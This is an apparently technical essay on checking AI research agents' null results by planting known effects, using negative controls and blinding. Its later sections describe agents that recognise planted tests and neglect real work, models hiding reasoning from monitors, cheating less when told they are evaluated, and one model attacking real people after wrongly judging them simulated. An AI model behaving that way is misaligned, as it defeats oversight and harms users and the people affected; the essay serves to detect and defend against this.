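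A self-test failed to detect one fault. To give every player identical delays, the researchers recorded 150 real-time games and replayed them. The replay program held the fire button down between decisions but counted only the shots fired when a new decision arrived, so 124 games had more kills than shots. Accuracy was about 99% in the replays, compared with 81% to 88% in the recordings. The self-test missed the fault because it compared the replay program with another program that held buttons down by the same rule. The researchers found the fault by comparing the replays with the recorded games, a check for which they had set a pass mark of 90% in advance. None of the 150 matched, and they discarded the results.

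A control should therefore come from something that the agent's code did not produce, and someone other than the agent should create it. In this study the self-tests were part of the analysis scripts, so the agents that wrote the scripts presumably knew what they had to find. Freezing a script prevents later changes, but the agent could already have written it to pass.

### Accidental leaks

Keeping a secret from a person mostly means not telling them. An agent may search every folder it can open as an ordinary part of its work, and it may come across the plant without looking for it. ARIA's agents, for instance, read the logs of earlier attempts. (Agents that look for such leaks on purpose need further precautions.)

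| Leak | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folders | The script that made the plant is two folders up | Run each trial in its own container, with only the files of the original experiment |
| File names and dates | `logs_planted.csv`, or one file newer than all the others | Use random codes as names and give all files the same date |
| Version history | `git log` lists a change to 400 end times | Put the plant in before creating the repository |
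| Memory between sessions | The agent's notes from an earlier trial mention "the artificial saving in group B" | Restore the notes to their original state before every trial |
| Other agents | A helper that made the plants also answers the research agent's questions | Use separate agents with no common folder or message channel |

Formatting differences that reveal a planted effect are easy to miss. If the program that plants the effect writes 12.50 where the original file has 12.5, the planted rows stand out. Every unplanted copy should go through the same program with the effect set to zero.

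Before the trial, comparing the planted folder with its unplanted copy, file by file, takes a few minutes. Only the values listed in the sealed record should differ. After the trial, the log shows which files the agent opened. If the agent saw the plant's details, the trial is void whatever the agent concluded, and a new plant has to replace the leaked one. Dropping only the leaked trials that the agent failed would inflate the estimate of its sensitivity.

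Plants also work only once, because after the record of them is opened, its contents can spread into notes, summaries and the next agent's instructions.

### Telling the agent that plants may occur

LIGO's analysts knew that the data might contain a plant but not whether it did. A similar notice could go into an agent's standing instructions: "Some data sets in this project may contain artificial effects, added to test the analysis. Analyse every data set as if it were real. If something looks artificial, leave it in and describe it in the file provided."

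Giving the notice is honest, and it makes accidental discovery less disruptive. An agent that finds an unexplained edit to its data might otherwise spend hours on it, alert someone or stop trusting the rest of the files. The notice also includes a request to report any suspicion before deleting anything. The danger is that an agent that expects fakes may react as the LIGO member did in 2015 and explain away a real effect, which would create the kind of false null that the check is meant to find. The agent may also work more carefully than it did before the notice.

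A check on a null that the agent has already reported should leave out the notice, because the aim is to learn how the agent performed under its original instructions, and the notice would change them. For new work, the notice can be included from the first day in both real and planted runs, so that the sensitivity measured in planted runs also applies to real ones. Many of the data sets should contain no plant, or the notice becomes a hint that one is present. Comparing detection rates for the same plants with and without the notice measures its effect.

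If the agent asks whether a particular file is planted, the person can decline to answer, and should also decline when the file is real. If the person falsely said that a planted file was real, the agent could not rely on later assurances, including the one that the final data are clean.

### When an honest agent removes a plant

Suppose the person plants a time saving in 20 copies of the coding-assistant logs. The agent finds the saving in 14 copies and misses it in 2. In the other 4, it notices that some tasks end before their last command, excludes those tasks as corrupt and reports no effect. The agent did nothing wrong in those 4 copies, but whether they count as misses depends on why it excluded the tasks.

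If an agent excludes a planted effect and would have excluded a real one for the same reason, the exclusion is a miss. An agent that drops every unusually fast task as an error, for example, would also drop tasks that a useful instruction had made fast. LZ treats its salt this way, counting the fake signal that its selection rules discarded as a loss that real signals would share. But if the agent excludes a task because it ends before its last command, the plant was faulty, since no real saving does that. The trial then shows only that the agent checks its timestamps.

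A simple test is to apply the agent's exclusion rule to the unplanted copy. If the rule removes nothing there, it may be triggered by a trace of the editing, and someone has to decide whether a genuine effect could leave the same trace. That person should not know how the trials came out and should use criteria from the sealed record, because it is tempting to excuse every miss as a bad plant.

In the example, the sensitivity is 14 of 16 (88%) if all four excluded plants were faulty and 14 of 20 (70%) if none were. The report should give both figures until repaired plants have replaced those four.

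When an agent reports a suspected plant during the check, the person should log the report without confirming it and keep it from other agents. If the raw data is read-only, the agent can exclude records from its analysis but can't erase them. This matters most with live data, where records the agent takes for plants may be real.

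## When the agent can recognise the plants

The checks described so far assume that an agent treats planted effects the same way as real ones. A strategic agent is one that would treat them differently if it could tell them apart. It could find every planted effect, neglect or spoil the real experiment, and still have an excellent detection rate.

An agent might do this because careful work takes effort and only the checks affect its reward. It might also have a hidden objective, like the models in the auditing games, and want to avoid a result that conflicts with it. Nobody knows how often research agents behave this way in ordinary work, but when researchers have told models to underperform on research tasks, the underperformance has sometimes gone unnoticed.

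### How recognition inflates the detection rate

The recognition probability, *d*, is the chance that the agent can tell a plant from a real effect. Let *s* be the agent's sensitivity to effects that it takes for real. In the worst case, the agent reports every plant it recognises and finds only a share *s* of the others. The share of plants that it finds overall, *r*, is then

*r* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

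The person checking the agent observes *r* but wants to know *s*:

*s* = (*r* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose the person plants a time saving in 100 copies of the coding-assistant logs and the agent finds it in 95. If the agent recognised 90 of those 95 as plants, it found only 5 of the other 10, so its sensitivity to an effect it believes is real is 50%. If it recognised all 95, it missed the other five, and that sensitivity could be zero.

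| Recognition probability | True sensitivity if the agent finds 95% of plants | Plants it must find without a miss to show a true sensitivity of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 14 |
| 50% | 90% | 29 |
| 80% | 75% | 74 |
| 90% | 50% | 149 |
| 95% | 0% | 299 |

The last column uses the same 95% confidence as the earlier bounds. A recognised plant doesn't help measure the agent's sensitivity, so halving the share of plants that go unrecognised roughly doubles the number of plants needed. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 shows only that *r* is at least 86%. If the agent recognises 80% of plants, its true sensitivity could be as low as 30%.

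The difference affects how far a null result can be trusted. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, lowering the sensitivity from 95% to 50% raised the chance that a null result was a missed effect from 2% to 18%.

Since *d* is hard to measure, it helps to calculate how large it would have to be to change the verdict. If the person needs a sensitivity of at least *s*\*, the break-even value is

*d*\* = (*r* − *s*\*) / (1 − *s*\*)

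Suppose an agent finds 95% of plants and needs a sensitivity of 80%. If it finds every plant it recognises, it would have to recognise 75% of all the plants for its sensitivity on the rest to be as low as 80%. The person checking the agent then only has to judge whether it could plausibly recognise that many.

The formula does not fit an agent that recognises plants and excludes them, as the honest agent did with tasks that had impossible timestamps. Such an agent's detection rate would understate its sensitivity.

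### Agents that only learned to find plants

An agent can find planted effects but miss real ones without meaning to. Suppose its developer trained it on thousands of data sets with planted effects and rewarded it for each one it found. If most of those plants shortened every task by the same percentage, the agent may have learned to look for that pattern. However hard it tried, it would then miss the effect of a real instruction that helps a lot with a few tasks and not at all with the rest.

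Hiding the plants better does not help with this problem, because the agent does not check whether an effect is planted. The problem calls for a test that uses either unfamiliar kinds of planted effect, made by a different method, or real effects that other researchers have established. A strategic agent could also pass that test if something about the files still revealed the plants.

One way to separate the two explanations is to change what the agent believes while keeping the data the same. The person gives a planted file and the usual project description to several fresh sessions of the agent, and tells half of them that the file is part of a check on whether the agent can find effects. The description leaves this out but contains nothing false. An agent that has merely practised on plants should do about equally well in both groups, while a strategic agent should do better when it is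 told about the check. Equal results are only weak evidence against strategy, because the agent may have recognised the file without being told.

### Whether current models notice tests

Current models often consider whether they are in a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarised findings from its tests of new models before release. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The news report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

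Models often consider that they might be in a test, but this need not affect what they do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema objects, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Suspecting a test could make a model's analysis either more or less careful.

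Models probably recognise tests more often than their outputs show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared internal activations with outputs in six models. Simple classifiers could tell from the activations whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use, yet in more than 93.9% of 3,000 samples per model, the output expressed no awareness of a test. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because evaluation prompts and ordinary chats also differ in style and subject, and a classifier may pick up those differences without the model drawing any conclusion from them.

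Searching the agent's log for remarks such as "this looks planted" is therefore worth doing, but finding none is weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the plant, and it may become weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model could also work out that a file is planted without writing that down. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening,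 some faster than expected.

### Why suspecting a test is not the same as identifying a plant

Putting AISI's 96% into the formula as *d* would be a mistake, because an agent that suspects a test in almost every run, planted or real, can't save its good work for the plants. To do that, it would have to be able to tell planted runs from real ones.

The formula can take account of this. Let *f* be the probability that the agent mistakes real data for a plant. It then works well on that share of the real data too, so its sensitivity to real effects is

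real sensitivity = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

Subtracting this from *r* gives the amount by which the check flatters the agent:

overestimate = (*d* − *f*) × (1 − *s*)

An agent that recognises plants may also mistake some share *f* of real data for plants. If it takes 96% of plants and 96% of real data for plants, its detection rate on plants doesn't overestimate its detection rate on real effects. Now suppose it recognises 90% of plants and mistakes 60% of real data for plants. If it finds every effect that it takes for a plant and half of those that it takes for real, it will find 95% of plants and 80% of real effects. The usual formula, which ignores *f*, would put the rate for real effects at 50%. When nobody has measured *f*, ignoring it is the cautious choice because it gives the lower estimate.

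A strong suspicion can also be wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The incident also shows that a high *f* can be harmful. The formula assumes that an agent does its best on anything it takes for a plant, but an agent that mistakes real data for a simulation may decide that nothing there matters and do careless or destructive work.

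An agent's behaviour also depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For planted effects, this suggests that a vague suspicion of being tested may change little, and that an agent that guesses the purpose wrongly could do worse on the plant than on real work. The main worry is an agent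 that knows the person wants to see whether it finds an effect of 5%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest hint that a current model can distinguish planted situations from natural ones. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of a set of tasks with deliberately planted opportunities to cheat. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. In one of the few planted tasks where it cheated often, adding a one-line notice that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same notice barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

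These results look like the pattern the formula describes, in which agents behave well on plants and worse on real cases. But the evidence is thin. The comparison with natural flaws uses a single task, the work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding about the added line fits better with the work by Hsu and Arnesen than it first seems to, because the line gives a clue to the test's purpose as well as its existence. Neither experiment used a planted scientific effect, so the probability that current agents would recognise one as planted is still unmeasured.

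### Planting after the agent hands over its pipeline

An agent can't react to plants that it never sees. The agent can write the pipeline, run the real experiment and hand everything over, after which an overseer freezes the pipeline, plants the effects and runs the code alone. The order is important:

1. Ask the agent to put every step into code, from switching on the treatment to the verdict, including the rule that decides between "effect" and "no effect".
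2. Rerun the frozen pipeline on the real data and confirm that it gives the null that the agent reported. Otherwise the agent may have handed over a better pipeline than the one it used.
3. Choose the sizes and positions of the plants at random, and only now, so that the agent could not have prepared for them.
4. Run the planted copies on a machine without a network connection, so that the code cannot consult the agent.

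If the pipeline uses a language model, for instance to decide which answers are refusals, that model might recognise the planted material. The person can test this stage with a second model or with answers that people have labelled.

Even when the agent takes no part in the check, its code may treat planted and real data differently. This can happen innocently if a script contains row numbers or dates that the agent worked out for the original file. An exclusion that removes part of the real effect may then leave a planted one intact. To look for such differences, the overseer can pass the real data through the planting program with the effect set to zero, give the file a random name and run the pipeline again. The result should be identical to the original. The conclusion should also stay the same if the overseer changes irrelevant details, such as the order of the rows or the labels of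 the groups.

Someone should also read the code for conditions that depend on anything other than the experiment's variables. This is feasible for 200 lines of analysis but much less so for 20,000. Neither the reruns nor the reading can prove that no hidden difference remains.

A frozen pipeline also leaves out the judgements the agent made before writing it. Suppose the agent decided that the March records in the coding-assistant logs were unreliable and deleted them before handing over the rest. If the instruction saved most of its time in March, most of the real effect is gone, but the pipeline can still fully recover a saving planted in the remaining months. The overseer should therefore plant the effect in the raw logs, including the records the agent excluded, and calculate the real result with and without each exclusion.

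The same applies to data the agent produced. If the agent trained both models in the duplicate-filter experiment with the filter off, by mistake or on purpose, plants in the recorded answers cannot reveal this. The overseer also needs to get the training script and run it once or twice on data with planted duplicates. These runs cannot show that the agent used the same script for the original models, so the overseer should also repeat the original comparison from scratch if the budget allows.

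Interpretation is the hardest stage to freeze. A fixed rule, such as "report an effect if the 95% interval excludes zero", prevents the agent from treating plants differently. But applying the rule won't reveal that a graph looks odd or that half of the runs are missing. If the output needs interpretation, a fresh session of the agent can work from the tables and figures alone, which probably contain fewer signs of editing than the raw files. A person, or a model from another company, should read some of the same outputs and compare conclusions.

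### Hiding the number of plants

Computer scientists met a version of this problem when they began distributing large calculations among strangers' computers. Some of these calculations search for an input that produces a certain output, such as the password that produces a given scrambled code. A supervisor gives each worker a block of possible inputs to check. Almost every block contains no solution, so workers usually report that they found nothing, and a worker can report this without doing the search.

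In 2001, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed a solution called ringers. The supervisor secretly picks a few inputs from the worker's block, calculates their outputs and adds these to the list of targets. The worker has to return every input it finds that produces a target. It can't tell the ringers from the real target, because they all look like random outputs.

With ten ringers, a worker that searches only 80% of the block finds all of them with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so the check catches it about nine times in ten. But a worker that knows there are ten can stop once it finds the tenth, which happens on average after 10/11 of the block, or 91%. It then passes the check every time, though the part it skipped, 9% on average, may contain the real solution.

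The supervisor therefore has to hide the number of real ringers. Golle and Mironov vary it and add bogus ringers, which are targets that no input in the block produces, so that the length of the list doesn't reveal how many the worker should find.

The same idea suits an agent that searches a large collection. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 transcripts for signs of sabotage and reports that there are none. The person can hide transcripts with known sabotage in the collection, but shouldn't use a round number or the same number each time. Drawing the number from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, works well. With an average of ten, the number will usually lie between 5 and 15. The number of plants the agent has already found then gives no information about how many are left. An agent that stopped after 91% of the transcripts would miss at least one plant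 about 60% of the time.

Ringers have limits that matter more for agents than for the original calculations. The mathematics of a scrambled code guarantees that a ringer looks like the real target, but nothing guarantees this for a made-up transcript. An agent that recognises the plants could search everything, report the plants and leave out a real case of sabotage. Hiding the number of ringers makes it risky to stop early but doesn't prevent this selective reporting. Hiding the number also helps mainly in searches with many separate places to look, because an agent that analyses one data set to answer one question has no series of ringers to find.

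### Avoiding repeated plants

Repeating a secret check can also reveal it. Companies that pay many people online to label images or texts often check the work with gold questions, whose answers are already known. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed how workers could identify these questions by working together. Writing a gold question costs money, so a job contains only a few, and each one goes to many workers.

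Suppose a job has 1,000 questions, of which 20 are gold. Fifty workers answer 100 questions each, including 10 gold ones. On average, a gold question comes up 25 times and an ordinary question between 4 and 5 times. No single worker can see the difference, but it is obvious to anyone who can count how often each question appears across all 50 workers.

Checco and colleagues built a browser tool that did this counting and tested it with data from a real platform. It also worked against various kinds of randomisation and against program-generated questions, because it grouped questions that were nearly the same. Workers who used the tool spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Recognition does damage only when the worker does poor work on everything else, which 1 − *s* accounts for in the formula.

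Copies of an agent can also compare experiments if they share notes, logs or a project memory. Giving the same planted file to 20 sessions, or making 20 files with one short script, produces repeats that stand out among experiments that occur only once. Separating the sessions, as is done to prevent accidental leaks, removes the simplest way to make this comparison. Using each plant once and making plants by several methods helps even if some information still passes between sessions.

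Reuse may be unavoidable when plants are expensive to make, as models with a planted property are. The person should then save them for the most important checks and compare the agent's results on first use with its later results. If the detection rate rises with each reuse, that suggests information about the plants has leaked.

### Modelling plants on real past effects

The more closely a plant resembles a real case, the fewer clues the agent has that it is a plant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied this idea to tests of OpenAI's chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from real conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In these tests, the models showed signs of thinking they were being evaluated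 about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

For a research agent, the equivalent is one of the team's past experiments in which somebody found an effect and later confirmed it. The person running the test restores the project folder to its state before the analysis, removes any mention of the result and gives it to the agent as a new task. The data, file names and untidiness are all real. To test smaller effects, the person can replace some treated records with untreated ones, for example so that half the effect remains.

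Tools are the weak point of a restored experiment. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model misuses its calculator, by a factor of 21. A restored experiment has similar problems if the agent queries a database that has since changed, or installs a software package that did not exist at the time. Recording what each tool returned during the original experiment helps, but the agent may make a request that the first analyst never made.

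Effects confirmed in past experiments are scarce, like other known effects, and the agent may have read about them. They were probably also fairly strong, so they may be easier to find than the effect that the null result is supposed to rule out.

According to the formula, the overestimate shrinks when real work looks more like a plant, so another option is to make the two hard to tell apart. The person can mix the real data with planted and shuffled copies, give every folder a random name, produce all the files with the same editing program, and have a fresh session of the agent analyse each folder. If the agent can't tell which folder is real, it can't single that one out for neglect. This requires many complete analyses, and it works only when the agent repeats the analysis under these conditions. It can't repair an experiment that the agent spoiled while collecting the data.

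### Estimating the recognition probability

None of these defences guarantees that plants go unrecognised, so the person should try to measure how recognisable they are. Asking the research agent itself would reveal that there are plants, and a strategic agent could lie. The usual substitute is a comparable model that has no part in the project:

1. Prepare at least 50 planted cases and 50 real ones that nobody will use in the check itself. Give them the same format, length and origin that the agent's files will have.
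2. Show them to the model one at a time, in random order, and ask whether each one contains an artificial effect.
3. Try several wordings of the question on a fifth of the cases, choose the best combination, and measure its performance on the rest.
4. Count how often the model calls a planted case planted, which estimates *d*, and how often it does so for a real case, which estimates *f*.

Suppose the model, when asked a fixed question chosen in advance, flags 30 of 50 planted cases and 10 of 50 real ones. Then *d* is about 60% and *f* about 20%. If the agent found 90% of the plants in the check, its sensitivity to effects it takes for real is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 75%. With only 50 planted cases, *d* could be as high as 72% (a one-sided 95% bound), which would reduce the sensitivity to 64%.

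*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to test how well models distinguish evaluations from real use. Twelve models judged 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model in the study did better than its older ones, and today's agents are newer than the models tested. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark on which the best score for transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

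Even with scores in this range, a strategic agent can act on its guesses fairly safely by neglecting only the cases it is most confident are real. The table shows how much real work it could neglect while still treating 95% of plants as plants. The calculation assumes that the agent's ratings of plants and of real cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Share of plants it works on carefully | Share of real cases it can neglect |
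|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 95% | 26% |
| 0.89 | 95% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 75% |

At 0.89, an agent that found every effect in what it took for plants and missed every effect in the rest would find 95% of plants but only 46% of real effects. The person should therefore ask the sorting model for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict, and look at *d* and *f* at several cut-offs.

For a strategic agent, the estimate of *d* is only a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The sorting model may not have tried its best, or may have hidden what it recognised for the same reasons that the agent might. The wording of the question also matters. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen for one model could understate another model's AUROC by as much as 0.08. And while the sorting model sees each case briefly, the research agent may spend days in the project folder, remember earlier tasks,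 and compare a file with others from the same source. Since *d* may be higher than the estimate, the true sensitivity may be lower than the formula gives.

The estimate can also be too high if the planted and real cases differ in a way that they won't in the actual check. Li and colleagues found that every judge, whichever company had made it, rated transcripts generated by Claude models as more like real use. Which model generated a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' ratings. If one model had written all the planted reports and another all the real ones, a judge could sort them by style without recognising any plants. Using the same model for both prevents this. But if the plants in the actual check will come from a different model than the real work, the sorting test should include that difference, because the agent can use it too.

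Asking the sorting model for its reasons shows how to improve the plants. If it points to a suspiciously even saving across all tasks, for example, the person can vary the saving and run the sorting test again on new cases. A model from another company is a useful second judge because it is less likely to share the agent's motives. However, it may miss signs that the agent would notice. The higher of the two estimates is safer to use in the formula.

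## Judging and reporting a null after the check

After the check, someone has to decide how much to trust the agent's null, based on the null itself, the number of planted effects the pipeline found, and the number of false alarms in the negative controls. These results usually fall into one of four patterns.

| Control results | What follows for the null | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline found the plants, and the negative controls were clean | Effects of the planted sizes and kinds are unlikely, if the confidence interval excludes them too | Report a calibrated null |
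| The pipeline missed the plants | The null is no evidence about the treatment | Confirm that the plants worked, find and repair the fault, then rerun the real data and test with new plants |
| The pipeline found the plants but also reported effects in the negative controls | The null may still carry some weight, but a bias could be hiding a real effect | Look at the size and direction of the false alarms, and remove their cause |
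| The pipeline found only plants above a certain size | Effects well above that size are unlikely, and smaller ones remain possible | Report the size, or improve the measurement if a smaller effect would matter |

Detection can depend on where the effect is planted. If the pipeline finds every effect planted in the recorded answers but misses a large one planted in the training data, the null result is not evidence against a real effect, because a real effect would have to pass through both stages.

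A set of negative controls can pass even if a few of them raise false alarms. With 20 controls and a test at the 5% level, at least one false alarm occurs 64% of the time. Four or more occur less than 2% of the time, so four would be a good reason to look for a fault.

If the pipeline missed the plants, it is worth checking the plants before repairing anything. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models whether pieces of hardware code matched their specifications. Each of 120 designs came in a correct and a buggy version. In six designs, the "bug" was harmless, and the code failed its test only because of a simulator quirk. Those six designs accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

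A reviewer that raises too many false alarms can still be reliable when it reports no bug. On the 114 sound designs, GPT-4.1 recognised 112 buggy versions but also called 67 of the correct ones buggy. Counting only the bugs it caught would miss these false alarms and make it look nearly perfect. It was right in 112 of the 179 cases (63%) where it called code buggy, and in 47 of the 49 (96%) where it called code correct, which is the null here.

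In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a null result multiplies the odds of a real effect by (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate). For GPT-4.1, this is 0.018 / 0.412, or about 0.04.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they may come from a constant bias. Suppose a scripting error adds 3 points to the treated group's score, so every negative control shows a gain of about 3 points. A null on the real data would then suggest that the treatment lowers the score by about 3 points and the error cancels the loss. Whoever judges the null therefore needs to know the size and sign of each false alarm, as well as how many there were.

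Systems that find only the larger planted effects vary greatly in how small an effect they can detect. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the strongest AI reviewers found 57–73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones. If one of the weakest reviewers finds nothing wrong with a paper, that is almost no evidence that the paper is sound.

Sometimes a tolerance in the code sets the cut-off, and changing it is easier than collecting more data. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a program that checks numerical claims and ignores differences below 0.005. A wider tolerance would have hidden every fault smaller than the tolerance. The narrow one caused no false alarms, since the program flagged none of the unaltered originals at any setting.

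### When a passed check misleads

Even if the pipeline finds every plant and the negative controls are clean, the null can be false.

The planted effects may have been stronger or cleaner than any real effect. For example, an agent's reviewer may immediately find a bug planted by changing a plus to a minus, but a real bug may be spread across several lines of plausible code and be harder to find. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted bugs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The real bugs came from language models that had tried to write correct code. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of scientific papers all did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that models with planted properties can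 also carry traces that natural ones lack.

The best way to test whether planted effects are too easy to detect is to run the pipeline on a few confirmed real effects or bugs of about the same size, then use the lower of the two detection rates. A quicker test is to compare the detection rate for plants with the rate the power formula predicts. If the formula predicts 60% and the pipeline finds 19 of 20 plants, the plants are probably too easy. The FDA similarly advises that an unusually high or low cure rate with an established antibiotic can mean the trial differed from earlier ones in some important way.

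A planted effect can also miss a fault if it enters the pipeline after the fault. Suppose an agent tests whether an extra paragraph in a model's instructions makes its answers shorter, but a length limit cuts the paragraph off before the model receives it. If someone plants an effect by shortening the recorded answers, the pipeline will find it every time. To catch this fault, they can replace the paragraph with "Answer every question in one word" and run the whole experiment again. If the answers stay as long as before, the text isn't reaching the model.

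Medical laboratories face the same problem. The CDC, the US public health agency, requires a control made from human cells for its coronavirus test, which shows that the laboratory can extract genetic material from a sample. Genetic material added after the extraction step would give a positive result even if extraction had failed.

The real effect may also differ in form from the planted ones. For example, an agent might fit a straight line to a model's accuracy at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random its output is) and find no slope. The person checking plants effects in which accuracy either rises steadily or falls steadily with temperature, and the pipeline finds them all. But if accuracy is really 70% at the lowest and highest settings and 76% halfway between them, the best straight line is still flat. Before trusting the null, the person should list the forms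 a real effect could plausibly take and plant each of them at a similar size. If the pipeline misses one, the null doesn't apply to effects of that form.

Finally, the agent may have adjusted the pipeline until it detected the plant. For example, it might miss a planted time saving, learn of the miss, and try four more statistical tests before one gives a significant result. No one has directly measured how often agents do this with plants, but Rewolinski and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex tended to anchor on the most favourable test. An agent that picks the most favourable of five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will report an effect in about 23% of data sets that contain none.

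After any repair, the final version needs new plants, new negative controls and another run on the real data. *From Prose to Properties* split its planted faults into those exposed during development and those held back. In one pair of results, the detection rates were 60% and 56% on the exposed faults and 63% and 59% on the held-back ones, showing no sign of tuning to the exposed faults. A sharp fall in detection on new plants would suggest such tuning.

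A strategic agent that recognises planted effects can also pass these tests, so the precautions against recognition matter even when all the results are good.

### How agents write up null results

A sound null result can become a false claim when the agent writes it up. *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, provides by far the largest sample of such reports. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project as 936 agents writing 936 studies in twelve weeks. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

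The project grew from one laboratory to five, then to 35. The people in these laboratories provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug it or edit the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server, opened 229 chat rooms, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. In most of their experiments, they trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

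The agents' numbers were much better than their interpretations. Agents auditing headline findings recalculated them from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A simple negative control, running the same number of requests without any self-improvement, would probably have produced the same collapse.

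Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, that advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Two AI judges scored the papers after reading only their text.

Asking another agent to read the write-up is of limited use. The journal's referees, who also saw only the text, found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so a draft that escaped the objection was only slightly more likely to be sound. Objections were more informative once tested. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data, and 77 of the 156 major ones overturned the main conclusion.

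Human researchers make the same mistake with null results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76–85% of such articles took the finding to mean there was no effect, and that only 4–8% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real one. None of the articles specified the smallest effect that would matter. An earlier study they cite found the error in 72% of 132 psychology abstracts. The coding rules differed, so these figures don't show whether agents are better or worse than people. Agents may have learned the mistake from the papers in their training data.

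Agents may also be less used to treating "no effect" as a claim in its own right. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent preprints, and every model proposed the absence of an expected effect far less often than people did. If an agent usually reports a null only after a positive hypothesis has failed, it has probably not decided beforehand how small an effect must be to count as none.

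Another common fault is claiming more than the experiment covered. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the researchers who had posed the question called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already pointed out that six failures don't establish a general absence. Showing that one of the six statistics could detect a planted signal would not have justified the broader claim either.

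An agent can also run the right controls and then ignore them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), agents chose their own questions about societal problems, carried out the studies on a laptop and wrote the papers. The research agent used GPT-6.1 Sol. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis from the agent's records before the agent revised each draft. Fujimura reports five consecutive runs, including those with disappointing results.

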